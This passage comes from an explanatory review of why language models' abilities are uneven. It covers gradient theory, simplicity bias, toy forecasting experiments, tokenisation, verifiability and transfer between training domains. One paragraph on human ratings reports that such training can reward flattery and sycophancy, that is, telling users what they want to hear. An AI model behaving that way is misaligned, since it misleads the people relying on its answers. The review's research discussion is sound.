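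The result depends almost entirely on two of those assumptions: that no step makes any capability worse, and that a capability's gain stays within fixed bounds of its share. If no step makes any capability worse, Eᵢ is capability i's share of the improvement at that step. Uneven energy then gives uneven gains almost by definition. The theory explains jaggedness only if it also explains why the energy is uneven.

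Their best answer is a mismatch between the objective and what people want. They imagine a loss that mostly rewards short-range prediction and gives a tiny weight, ε, to behaviour that stays coherent over long stretches. A capability that helps only with the long-range part grows at a rate proportional to ε, so with an ε of 0.01 it grows a hundred times more slowly than it would at full weight. The three-skill illustration shows the same mechanism.

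A capability with a small weight in the training objective can still improve if it shares structure with others. Shu and Wei measure the coupling between two capabilities by the angle between the directions that improve them, on a scale from −1 to 1. Training one capability also improves the other if the coupling is positive, as programming did for logic puzzles, and damages it if the coupling is negative, which is called interference. Jaggedness should therefore be worst when the budget is concentrated on a few capabilities and couplings are weak or negative. However, the theorems assume that no capability gets worse, so they don't cover cases where interference causes a net loss. Experiments on transfer are needed to measure how strongly real domains are coupled.

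The paper reports no experiments. It predicts that uneven gradients early in training will forecast later jaggedness better than a model's size does, and that adding objectives for neglected capabilities will revive them. Testing these predictions would require choosing which capabilities to include and how to score them, and different choices could give a different J.

### Why easy patterns come first

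Gradient descent works best when partial progress lowers the loss, but for some skills it doesn't. In a parity problem, for example, a network sees a string of 0s and 1s and has to decide whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. A network that checks all but one of those positions still does no better than chance, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow at the start. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes parity as a standard hard case for gradient-based learning.

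Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a small network on two parity problems, one ten times as common as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rare problem only after it had finished the common one, but the rare problem took about twice as long to learn, not ten times as long. The delay depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into parameter changes. With plain gradient descent, a skill that is ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as long to learn. Some optimisers use only the direction of each slope, not its size. With these, the common skill determines almost every direction until the network has learned it. The common skill's slope then shrinks, and the rare skill improves at full speed.

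A developer can therefore change a network's capability profile by changing the optimiser, even if the objective and the data stay the same. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses an idealised version of Muon, a recent optimiser, and finds that it learns rare and common patterns more evenly than gradient descent does. A possible drawback is that the network relies more on misleading patterns.

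How often a skill comes up also limits whether a network can learn it from a given amount of text. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) sets out a model of learning in which a skill is learnable only if the text contains enough relevant examples. If a skill takes 1,000 examples and comes up once in a million words, the network needs a billion words. In this model, the network learns the learnable skills from the most to the least common until it runs out of parameters.

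In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks during the training of language models from four families, including one model trained largely on code and another largely on ordinary language. The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical. If frequency alone determined the order, models trained on such different texts should have learned the tasks in different orders. Copying came first and multi-step arithmetic came late. Tasks that combine two operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", mostly came after the individual operations. The natural explanation is that some tasks are harder or depend on others, though such basic skills may also have appeared with similar frequency in the different texts. The orders are similar when a task counts as learned at a fixed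 level of accuracy, but not when it counts as learned at a fixed fraction of each model's own best accuracy.

Within a single task, networks tend to rely on the simplest pattern that works, which is called simplicity bias. The preference for simple patterns that Goldblum and colleagues found helps a learner do well in many domains, but it can also leave useful patterns unlearned. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the two classes apart, but the networks used only the digits. In another experiment, the networks relied on a simple feature that could identify the class correctly at most 95% of the time and ignored more complicated features that could do so every time.

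The gradient explains why a network neglects the complicated features. Once the network can classify an example from one feature, that example adds little to the loss and so gives little push to learn anything else. With the usual classification loss, this push is proportional to the probability the network gives to wrong answers. If there are two classes and the network goes from guessing to being 99% sure of the right one, the probability it gives to the wrong one falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so the push becomes fifty times weaker. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), neither longer training nor several common remedies made a network learn the neglected feature.

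Networks may rely on an easier pattern even when they can learn a harder one. According to *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), networks that classified images by texture relied on a few coarse patterns even though fine detail predicted the answer better. They learned to use the fine detail when there were no coarse patterns.

More data can also push a network towards harder patterns. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. This description includes a fixed number of bits for the rule, plus some bits for each example that the rule predicts badly. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits plus 0.1 per example, and a complicated but perfect rule takes 1,000 bits. The simple rule gives a shorter description up to 9,000 examples, and the complicated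 one does after that. In their experiments, networks judged whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. With little data they relied on the digit's colour, which was only a rough guide, and with more data they switched to its shape. Across all experiments, the predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

Researchers mean several different things by "simple", and *Position* (2026) suggests that some of the bias toward simple patterns may be a preference for frequent ones, since frequent patterns in nature are often simple. The two explanations call for different remedies, because developers can easily add examples of a rare pattern but can't make a hard pattern simple. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that networks can do much worse on one group of examples than on another even when the data are balanced, so difficulty matters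 apart from frequency.

### Skills that help only later

A network may also learn features that don't help with its current prediction. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, identify two ways this happens in a model that predicts a sequence step by step. Information computed at one step may be useful at a later one, so training on errors at the later step teaches the network to compute it early. The network also uses the same parameters at every step, so a computation it learns for one step runs at all the others too.

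One test of this used a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. The network still tracked these squares, but less accurately than the ones that mattered for the next move. So training builds only what lowers the loss, but it counts the loss over the whole sequence. A skill that looks useless at one moment can still develop, though it is likely to be weaker.

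### An experiment with every answer known

It is hard to say exactly which intermediate skills a large language model needs for a task. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) therefore invented a game in which every correct answer is known.

In each round the network receives a board of four records, each of which puts one of six weights into one of five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weights in each slot. The upper layer is to forecast what kind of board will come next, and only slot 1 matters for this. With weights measured in twelfths, a board is low if its slot-1 sum is 12 or less, high if it is 24 or more, and neutral in between. A hidden switch, initially off, sets the probabilities for the next board. A high board turns it on, a low board turns it off and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. While the switch is off, the next board is low with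 probability 1/2, and neutral or high with probability 1/4 each. While it is on, the probabilities for low and high are swapped. Forecasting well requires classifying the slot-1 sum and remembering the last board that wasn't neutral.

Tsiokos trained small networks only to make the forecast. The networks had about 40,000 parameters and a memory that carries over between rounds, and Tsiokos trained each version three times from different random starting points. Tsiokos then used probes, which are simple classifiers, to test whether a quantity could be read from a network's internal state. A probe could read the slot-1 sum on 26–37% of boards before training and 97–98% after. For the other four slots, which don't affect the forecast, the figure fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. A more flexible probe could still read those sums on about 38% of boards, down from 60%, so the information was harder to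 read but had not disappeared. In a different version of the game, where the forecast could depend on any slot, the probes read all five sums on 88–95% of boards.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found much the same in networks trained to classify images by shape, texture or colour. Training made the property that a network needed easier to read from its internal state and made the other properties harder to read, though they could still be read with above-chance accuracy.

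The forecasts were excellent on average, with a mean error of at most 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0135 for a forecaster that reads the current board perfectly but ignores earlier ones. Tsiokos then constructed histories in which a low or high board was followed by up to eight neutral ones. In the worst cases the networks put about 0.25 of the probability in the wrong place. That is the full difference between the two correct forecasts, so these errors were as bad as getting the switch wrong. They barely affect the average because eight neutral boards in a row come up only once in about 65,000 tries. These networks' training also didn't include long neutral runs, because it left out the third neutral board in a row. Later networks were trained on long runs and made smaller errors, but none of the nine met all of Tsiokos's criteria for reliability.

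Tsiokos also checked three of the later networks on all 24,435 possible sets of sums. The networks misclassified 58, 328 and 87 boards. More than 90% of these mistakes were on boards within one-twelfth of a cutoff, though only 4% of all boards are that close.

Teaching the sums directly didn't fix this. Networks that Tsiokos also trained to report the sums got all five right on about 80% of boards, but their forecasts treated 473 to 815 boards as the wrong category, more than before. The part of the network that made the forecast didn't receive the reported sums. In a follow-up, feeding the reported sums into that part cut the mistakes from between 331 and 725 to between 39 and 117. The format also mattered: networks given the exact sums made at most two such mistakes when each possible value had a separate input, but between 10 and 317 when the sums were given as ordinary numbers.

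Further training could also destroy a skill that had been perfect. Tsiokos took a network that added up every board correctly and continued training it on the forecast alone. After a single update, the three runs were right on only 13, 2 and 11 boards out of a sample of 128. A second experiment tested the 1,555 possible sequences of weights in one slot and compared several ways of making the update:

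| Update | Sequences still correct after one update (three runs, out of 1,555) |
|---|---|
| AdamW, a standard optimiser | 393, 5, 518 |
| AdamW with steps a tenth as large | 1,554, 1,468, 1,553 |
| Plain gradient descent | 1,440, 89, 1,495 |
| No forecast gradient reaching the sums | 1,555, 1,555, 1,555 |

The last row shows that the updates for the forecast caused the damage. When Tsiokos also kept the sums in the objective, nearly all of the skill survived. Even the worst of the three runs was right on 24,419 of the 24,435 boards at the end of training. This fits the basic account of gradient descent, in which nothing corrects damage to a skill that has no weight in the loss. The result also shows that Shu and Wei's assumption that no step makes a capability worse can fail at the first step.

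It isn't clear why one update does so much harm. Step size probably matters, since smaller steps did far less damage, but Tsiokos couldn't separate its effect from that of the update's direction or of how narrowly the network had been getting its answers right. The forecasting errors are also only partly explained. Of 42 faulty forecasts Tsiokos examined closely, 20 came with a misread board and 3 with a fault in carrying information between rounds, leaving 19 unexplained. Some networks that received perfect sums still failed the reliability criteria.

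All of these results come from one family of games, with three runs of each version. The largest language model whose learning order Liu, Sun and colleagues tracked has 13 billion parameters, more than 300,000 times as many as these networks. Tsiokos leaves open whether large models lose or neglect intermediate skills in the same way.

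## Why are language models uneven?

Language models are far larger than Tsiokos's networks, and developers train them on several objectives, first to imitate text and then to earn rewards from programs and good ratings from people. Their skills also depend on the form in which they receive text and pictures, because they can't use detail that is missing from their input.

### A model that solves only hard puzzles

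A model trained by imitation becomes expert at the cases that are common in its examples, which aren't always the cases people find easy. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model's language had 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop to end the game. Each sentence described the board in 16 symbols, then gave the number of each tile that moved. Bhatia had an ordinary puzzle-solving program solve a million random boards, and trained the model to predict the next symbol in those solutions.

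The trained model solved 2,998 of 3,000 random boards it had never seen, 2,996 of them with exactly the same moves as the program. It can't have done this from memory, because the training set covered only 0.00001% of the puzzle's about 10.5 trillion arrangements.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. It made a few wrong moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that was stuck. It also lost when the board was already solved and it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first mistakes a probability of more than 97%.

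The cause is the training distribution. A random board is almost always well scrambled. Most need at least 30 moves, and only about one in three million needs 20 or fewer, so the million training boards probably included none that easy. Only three of the 10.5 trillion arrangements are solved or one move from solved. A person sees an easy board as a simpler version of the same problem, but it is unlike any starting position the model saw in training.

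Choosing boards at random gave easy boards almost no weight, even though the method seems neutral. Ordinary text may have similar gaps. People seldom write that a car has to be at the car wash to get clean, and they often recommend walking short distances. That would explain the chatbots' advice to Weeraman, though it is only a guess.

### Likely and unlikely answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted failures of this sort in full-size models from the training objective alone, which is to predict each word from the words before it (autoregression). They expected models to do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where only one answer is possible.

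One of their eleven tasks was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People in online forums use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers, and it is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of 2. The procedure is the same for both, but OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decoded rot-13 much better. In one example with a shift of 12, the hidden sentence was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

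The wording of the hidden message mattered as well. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were ordinary sentences, but only 13% when they were jumbles of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second is how common that answer is as a piece of text. A model that had mastered the cipher would give every wrong answer a first factor of zero, so the second wouldn't matter. Suppose instead that a slightly unsure model gives the right answer a first factor of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, but the wrong answer is twenty times as common. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 2, which makes the wrong answer more than twice as probable. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' behaviour should look as if they did this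 calculation, not that they actually do it.

The same pattern appeared in tasks unrelated to codes. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 but 17% when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

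Those results are now out of date, but training for reasoning did not remove the effect at first. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed, and o1 was 99.9% accurate even on rare tasks such as forming acronyms from the second letters of words. But it produced much more hidden reasoning for these than for ordinary acronyms, and the gap came back when the tasks got harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse.

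Cheng, Griffiths and Snell ran a more direct test in November 2026. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, they gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which of the 26 possible shifts had produced them. No shift was more plausible than any other, but each model clearly favoured some, and the favoured shifts differed between models. This comes close to measuring P(answer) alone.

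Rare words also make grammar harder. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), six models with no training beyond pretraining gave yes-or-no judgements of sentences. On one test of passive sentences, their average accuracy fell from 91% with common words to 76% with very rare ones. That was among the largest drops, and by another measure accuracy on one construction rose slightly. *FreqBLiMP* cautions against attributing the drops entirely to a loss of grammatical knowledge. A model might know how passives work but not whether a particular rare verb can form one. Neither of these checks covers the strongest models of late 2026, so we don't know how much of the effect remains in them.

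### Letters and pixels

Before a language model receives text, a program cuts it into tokens, chunks that are often several letters long, and the model gets a list of numbers for each one. "Strawberry" might become "st", "raw" and "berry". A person can count the r's by looking at the word, but *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains that the model would need to have learned which letters each token contains.

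This is a real obstacle, but people often overstate it. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, so it could in principle store the number of r's in each token and add them up (0 + 1 + 2 = 3), as *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out. Models do learn how their tokens are spelled. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, both got more than 99% right.

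In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested seven models on words of four to ten letters. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time but found the position of its last occurrence only 32% of the time. Counting accuracy was almost unrelated to the number of tokens in the word (a correlation of −0.05) and more strongly related to the number of times the letter occurred (−0.31). Models were less accurate at finding a letter's first position when the letter was in a longer token (−0.23). So tokens seem to interfere more with locating letters than with counting them.

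*Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) attributes more of the problem to tokens. It tested models on generated strings of letters instead of words. The models showed no meaningful ability to count letters with ordinary tokens, but they could count when the letters were separated and they reasoned step by step. The use of strings instead of words may explain the disagreement, since models have had far more chances to learn the spelling of words than of arbitrary strings. The models also counted rare letters 6–12% better than common ones, the reverse of what McCoy and colleagues' account would suggest. The paper tentatively proposes that a common letter's list of numbers carries more unrelated information, which interferes with counting.

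Pictures are a harder case because detail can be lost permanently. Many models use an encoder that cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. Developers commonly train encoders to match pictures with their captions. A caption may well mention a spaniel, but it will hardly ever mention that two circles overlap by a few pixels, so training does little to make the encoder preserve that detail. This probably contributed to the failure with overlapping circles that Karpathy described in 2024. A model can learn a token's spelling once and reuse it, but it can't learn the geometry of a new picture in advance. If the encoder has dropped a detail, more reasoning won't recover it, though enlarging part of the picture might.

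### Practice that a program can check

Models became much better at mathematics and programming than at most other things, and imitation doesn't explain why. In his essay *Verifiability* (November 2025), Karpathy argues that older software automated whatever people could specify and that neural networks automate whatever people can verify. A system can practise a task if it can restart after each attempt, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each.

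Programming meets all three conditions. If a test takes one second, a single computer can score 86,400 attempts a day, while a person who needs ten minutes to judge an essay can score 48 in an eight-hour day. Corporate strategy meets none of them, because nobody can restart the company, each attempt takes years, and people will disagree about the score. Karpathy therefore expects checkable tasks to advance quickly, perhaps beyond the best experts, and expects creative work, strategic work, and tasks that need common sense to lag.

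Karpathy's *The space of minds* explains this unevenness in terms of optimisation pressure, meaning whatever a process of selection or training rewards and punishes. It contrasts language models with animals, which evolved in a dangerous world where failing at any one of many tasks could kill them. Language models are under pressure to imitate text, collect rewards and please users, and failing at one task, such as counting the r's in "strawberry", is not fatal to them.

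On this view, evolution gives animals a high capability floor (the level a system reaches on its weakest abilities), but training does not give language models one. This contrast holds only for tasks that affected survival, which excludes tasks like multiplying ten-digit numbers.

By April 2026 Karpathy had concluded that checkability was only part of the explanation. In Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), the transcript of a talk with investors, he explains the unevenness by what is "verifiable" plus what "labs care" about. Laboratories could build practice environments for many checkable tasks but don't, because the skills aren't worth much. Karpathy also thinks data explain some apparent leaps in general ability. GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5, and he attributes much of this to someone at OpenAI having added a huge amount of chess to the pretraining data.

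Money affects what laboratories work on and what they buy. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy writes that coding is especially valuable to business customers, so the largest part of the team works on it. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, more than 35 companies had formed to sell training environments. Some hire developers overseas to copy sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats so that models can practise using them.

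Data coverage also produces unevenness inside a checkable domain. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes Karpathy on using coding agents for nanochat, a project whose code he had arranged in an unusual way. The agents were good at routine code, which is common on the internet, but they kept misinterpreting his code by treating it as conventional. That was in October 2025, and by his own account the agents improved sharply two months later.

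A summary of the Sequoia talk, which an AI wrote and Karpathy posted, turns all this into a rough formula. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, gives it as

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

The formula works better as a checklist. Multiplying the factors implies that performance can't spike on a skill with almost no economic value, but it did on chess. The formula also counts economic value twice, since economic value matters mainly because it attracts attention. Since laboratories publish little about what they train on, an outsider can explain almost any strength after the fact by supposing that somebody worked on it.

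Some of the unevenness that users notice comes from differences between models. Willison points out that in April 2026 ChatGPT's voice mode was still running on a model from the GPT-4o era, so its mistakes were very weak evidence about the abilities of OpenAI's best coding model at the time.

### What human ratings reward

Mitchell describes how developers train models for conversation. Workers pick the best of several answers to the same request, and developers train the model on those choices. This rewards whatever the workers like when they read an answer, such as a clear and friendly tone, and it can also reward flattery. Karpathy thinks selecting models by how many people use them each day produces sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

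Raters can only reward qualities they can see. Someone comparing two one-page answers can judge the style, but not whether the advice will still look good in a year. Such comparisons also won't teach a model that a 182-page paper should have been 20 pages long. This might partly explain why Fable did so well on local faults and so badly on the shape of whole projects, but we would need to know much more about Anthropic's training to confirm it.

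Public leaderboards also push laboratories to train some skills more than others. In his review of 2025, quoted in hsu.cy (2025), Karpathy says models are optimised for, among other things, votes on LM Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. He adds that benchmarks are checkable almost by definition, so laboratories end up building practice tasks similar to them. A model may therefore be unusually good at the very skills that people measure.

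### Cases that checkability doesn't predict

Models are very good at some things no program can score. Mitchell's list includes conversation on almost any subject, prizewinning art and chart-topping songs. Fable's newsletter business is another example. These are consistent with Karpathy's essay, which allows that a model can also acquire skills by imitation or by generalising from other training. The checkability theory is therefore about which skills improve fastest after a model has learned by imitation. It doesn't predict how good a model is at a given skill, because a model can become good at conversation, for example, by imitating a billion conversations.

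Karpathy also told the Sequoia audience that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, for instance by having a panel of language models judge writing. If that counts as verification, the theory explains much less, because it no longer rules out fast progress in any domain. AI judges are also a much weaker check than a test suite, as the polishing of Mollick's virtual worlds showed. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that OpenAI was rumoured in mid-2025 to have a universal verifier for all domains, but that nothing concrete had shipped by April 2026.

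Models can also fail to learn tasks that are easy to check. Long multiplication is one example. University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes research in which standard fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) failed to teach it. The model has to store partial products and use them many steps later, and it doesn't learn to do that through ordinary training. This doesn't directly refute Karpathy, because fine-tuning isn't reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty, since a model has to solve a problem some of the time before it can be rewarded for doing so. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts will almost certainly earn no reward, and there will be nothing to reinforce.

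Often a model is poor at a task simply because nobody has trained it on that task. Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes how leading models of early 2025 failed at sliding puzzles and tic-tac-toe, even though both are trivial to check. Sotala was certain that the models would have no difficulty with these tasks after training on them. It worried him that their other training hadn't transferred well enough to make this unnecessary. A laboratory can readily train a model on tasks that are easy to check, but the model's competence still depends on which tasks the laboratory chooses.

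### Missing skills and hidden ones

A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill or because the test didn't bring the skill out. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that unlikely answers are harder for language models, not that models can't produce them, and they noted that better prompts could raise accuracy substantially.

Rare ciphers are a good example. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded a message correctly when it wrote out what each letter stood for, but got an encoding task wrong when it answered straight away. Writing out the method doesn't always work, and another answer in the same paper has sound reasoning but a wrong result. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) gave models written instructions for the task, which helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained what to do at the end of the alphabet. With a shift of 10, though, GPT-4o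 did worse. Uzan and Pinter note that letter counting also improves somewhat when a model is told to spell the word first or is allowed to run code.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden counting ability in twelve models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to answer immediately whether a letter occurred one, two or three times in a word. They were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1". Yet simple probes could recover the correct count from the models' internal states. Some components in the last layers then lowered the probability of the correct answer. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the correct answer and then suppress it.

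That claim may be too strong. A probe can find information that the model can't use. The best evidence of cause comes from experiments that swapped internal states between prompts, but these included only prompts where the model already leaned towards the right answer, so they can't show directly why it fails on the others.

Bhatia's puzzle model can solve a board that is one move from the end when it reaches that board after a long run of moves, but not when the game starts there. No probe is needed to find this hidden skill. Every solution passes through such a board, and the model finishes nearly all its games, so it regularly makes the correct last move.

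Tools need separate treatment because a model with a calculator gets the product right whether or not its network can multiply. The user may not care, but a correct answer isn't evidence that the network learned multiplication in training. A very detailed prompt is a borderline case, since the model may be learning the method from the prompt.

| What makes the failure go away | What it suggests |
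|---|---|
| Different wording, or time to reason | The model had the skill but the first prompt didn't bring it out |
| Instructions that spell out the method | The model can follow the method but may not have known or chosen it |
| Separated letters or an enlarged image | The original input hid some of the detail |
| A calculator or code | The model can use the tool, but may still lack the skill itself |
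| Only further training | The skill was probably missing |

Nobody can be certain about the last row, because nobody can try every prompt. A few consistent successes are enough to show that a model has a skill, but many failures only make it more likely that the model lacks it.

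## Does training on one kind of task improve others?

Training a language model on one kind of task often improves its performance on others, an effect researchers call transfer. It can also make performance on other tasks worse, which is called interference. If transfer were strong between all kinds of tasks, laboratories could train a model on mathematics and code and expect its other skills to improve as well. In practice, much of the transfer researchers have measured seems to come from bringing out skills the model already had.

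### How one task affects another

A network uses many of the same parameters for every task, so a training step for one task also changes how it performs on others. Shu and Wei's formula for how a step changes a capability can be adapted to two tasks. If g_A and g_B are the gradients of the losses on tasks A and B, a step of size η on task A changes the loss on task B by about

−η(g_A · g_B)

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. If g_A · g_B is negative, the gradients conflict and task B gets worse.

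If a network has only two parameters, and g_A is (3, 1) and g_B is (−1, 2), the product is −3 + 2 = −1, so the gradients conflict. With a step size of 0.01, a step on A alone lowers A's loss by 0.10 and raises B's by 0.01. A step on both tasks follows the sum of the gradients, (2, 3), and lowers A's loss by 0.09 and B's by 0.04. Training on a mixture can therefore improve both tasks even when they conflict, while training on A alone gradually damages B. This is how Tsiokos's small networks lost the ability to add up their boards. Researchers call such a loss catastrophic forgetting when it is severe.

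Gradients from two tasks tend to point in similar directions when the tasks rely on the same internal features. Checking an intermediate result is useful in both algebra and debugging, so a feature that supports checking can improve both. Training on one task can also teach habits of answering that help on others. A model that learns to reason before it answers, or to put its final answer where the grading program looks for it, will score higher on many tests without learning anything about their subjects.

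### Practice in one domain, tests in another

Most early research on reinforcement learning for reasoning used only mathematics and code. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, tables, and "simulation" (working out a program's output or input without running it). They took two of Alibaba's open Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained copies on 3,000 problems each from a single domain, and tested each copy on all six.

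Mathematics, code and science improved readily when the practice problems came from other domains, but logic, simulation and tables improved much only with practice in the same domain. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's pretraining, which included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice brings out those skills, whereas the model has to learn the others. Practice in other domains also helped more on easy mathematics tests than on hard ones. On zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house given a list of clues, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on all six domains scored 39.4 out of 100, while two models of the same size trained mainly on mathematics scored 1.0 and 0.6.

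In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Practice problems | Mathematics test | Science test | Knights and knaves | Other puzzles |
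|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Knights and knaves | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Other puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Practice on knights and knaves puzzles helped with mathematics almost as much as practice on mathematics did, but the reverse was not true. Puzzles about liars seem unlikely to teach algebra, and the starting scores suggest that the model already knew much of the mathematics. Yang and colleagues recorded about 40% on the mathematics test at the start of training. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured 71.6% for the same model on the same test, also before training. This difference must come from how the two teams ran the test, and it is larger than any gain in the mathematics column.

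Yin and colleagues also compared practice on mathematics with practice on conversation. One copy of the model worked on 5,000 mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another copy answered 5,000 open-ended requests, and its replies were scored by a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The two copies scored almost the same on the mathematics test (79.8% and 79.2%) and on a programming test (82.9% and 82.3%, up from 58.5%). On AlpacaEval, a test of conversation, the score rose from 4.3 to 29.9 after practice on mathematics and to 61.2 after practice on conversation.

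Better formatting explains little of the mathematics gain here, because formatting errors spoiled only 1.8% of the untrained model's answers. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20% with either kind of training. The conversation scores are less reliable because they come from an AI judge that may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. However, a gap remained on another conversation test after an adjustment for length and style. If the result holds for larger models, training on checkable tasks improves conversation only about half as much as training on conversation does.

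Researchers don't agree on which domains improve others and which benefit from training elsewhere. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reported improvements over the untrained model in nine of twelve pairings of four domains. Training on mathematics helped the other domains most, but training on them did little for mathematics. Yang and colleagues found the reverse. An asymmetry between two domains may therefore depend as much on the starting model and the tests as on the domains themselves.

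### Imitation or reinforcement

A developer can also train a model by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to reproduce worked solutions, usually from a stronger model. This is imitation, as in pretraining, but with chosen examples. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared it with reinforcement learning in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They first tested more than 20 public models and found that many that were good at mathematics had improved little or become worse at other tasks. The models trained by reinforcement learning usually did better.

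These models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated a larger Qwen model's solutions, while the other received rewards for correct answers.

| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
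| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting made-up claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning probably causes less forgetting because it works on the model's own attempts, so the model can improve while staying close to where it started. Imitation pulls the model towards text that it might never have written. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes earlier research that gives this explanation. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the probabilities of the model's words much more than reinforcement learning did. Their measure of internal change fits the explanation less well. On tasks that need little reasoning, it was 38.2 for the copy trained by imitation and 36.9 for the copy trained by reinforcement learning,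 although the copies' average scores on those tasks were 21.1 and 53.2.

Some of the scores also reflect the form of the answers. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so a model that always said yes would score far higher than the imitating copy's 2.3%. That copy had probably stopped giving answers that the test could score, which is a fault but not a loss of knowledge. The team's summary measure of transfer has a similar problem because it uses percentage gains. Nearly nine-tenths of the second copy's gain on reasoning tasks outside mathematics comes from one planning test, where its score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The same untrained model scored 54.3 on that test when another team ran it.

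Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that much of the apparent failure of imitation came from stopping training too early. They trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 worked mathematics solutions. After one pass through the data, they saw the usual large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. They kept going for eight passes. On several tests outside mathematics, scores fell at first, then recovered and passed their starting level. Programming rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, science from 44.1% to 63.3%, and instruction-following from 64.2% to 68.9%. Early in training, the model wrote very long answers that kept returning to unproductive ideas, and the answers became shorter as the scores recovered.

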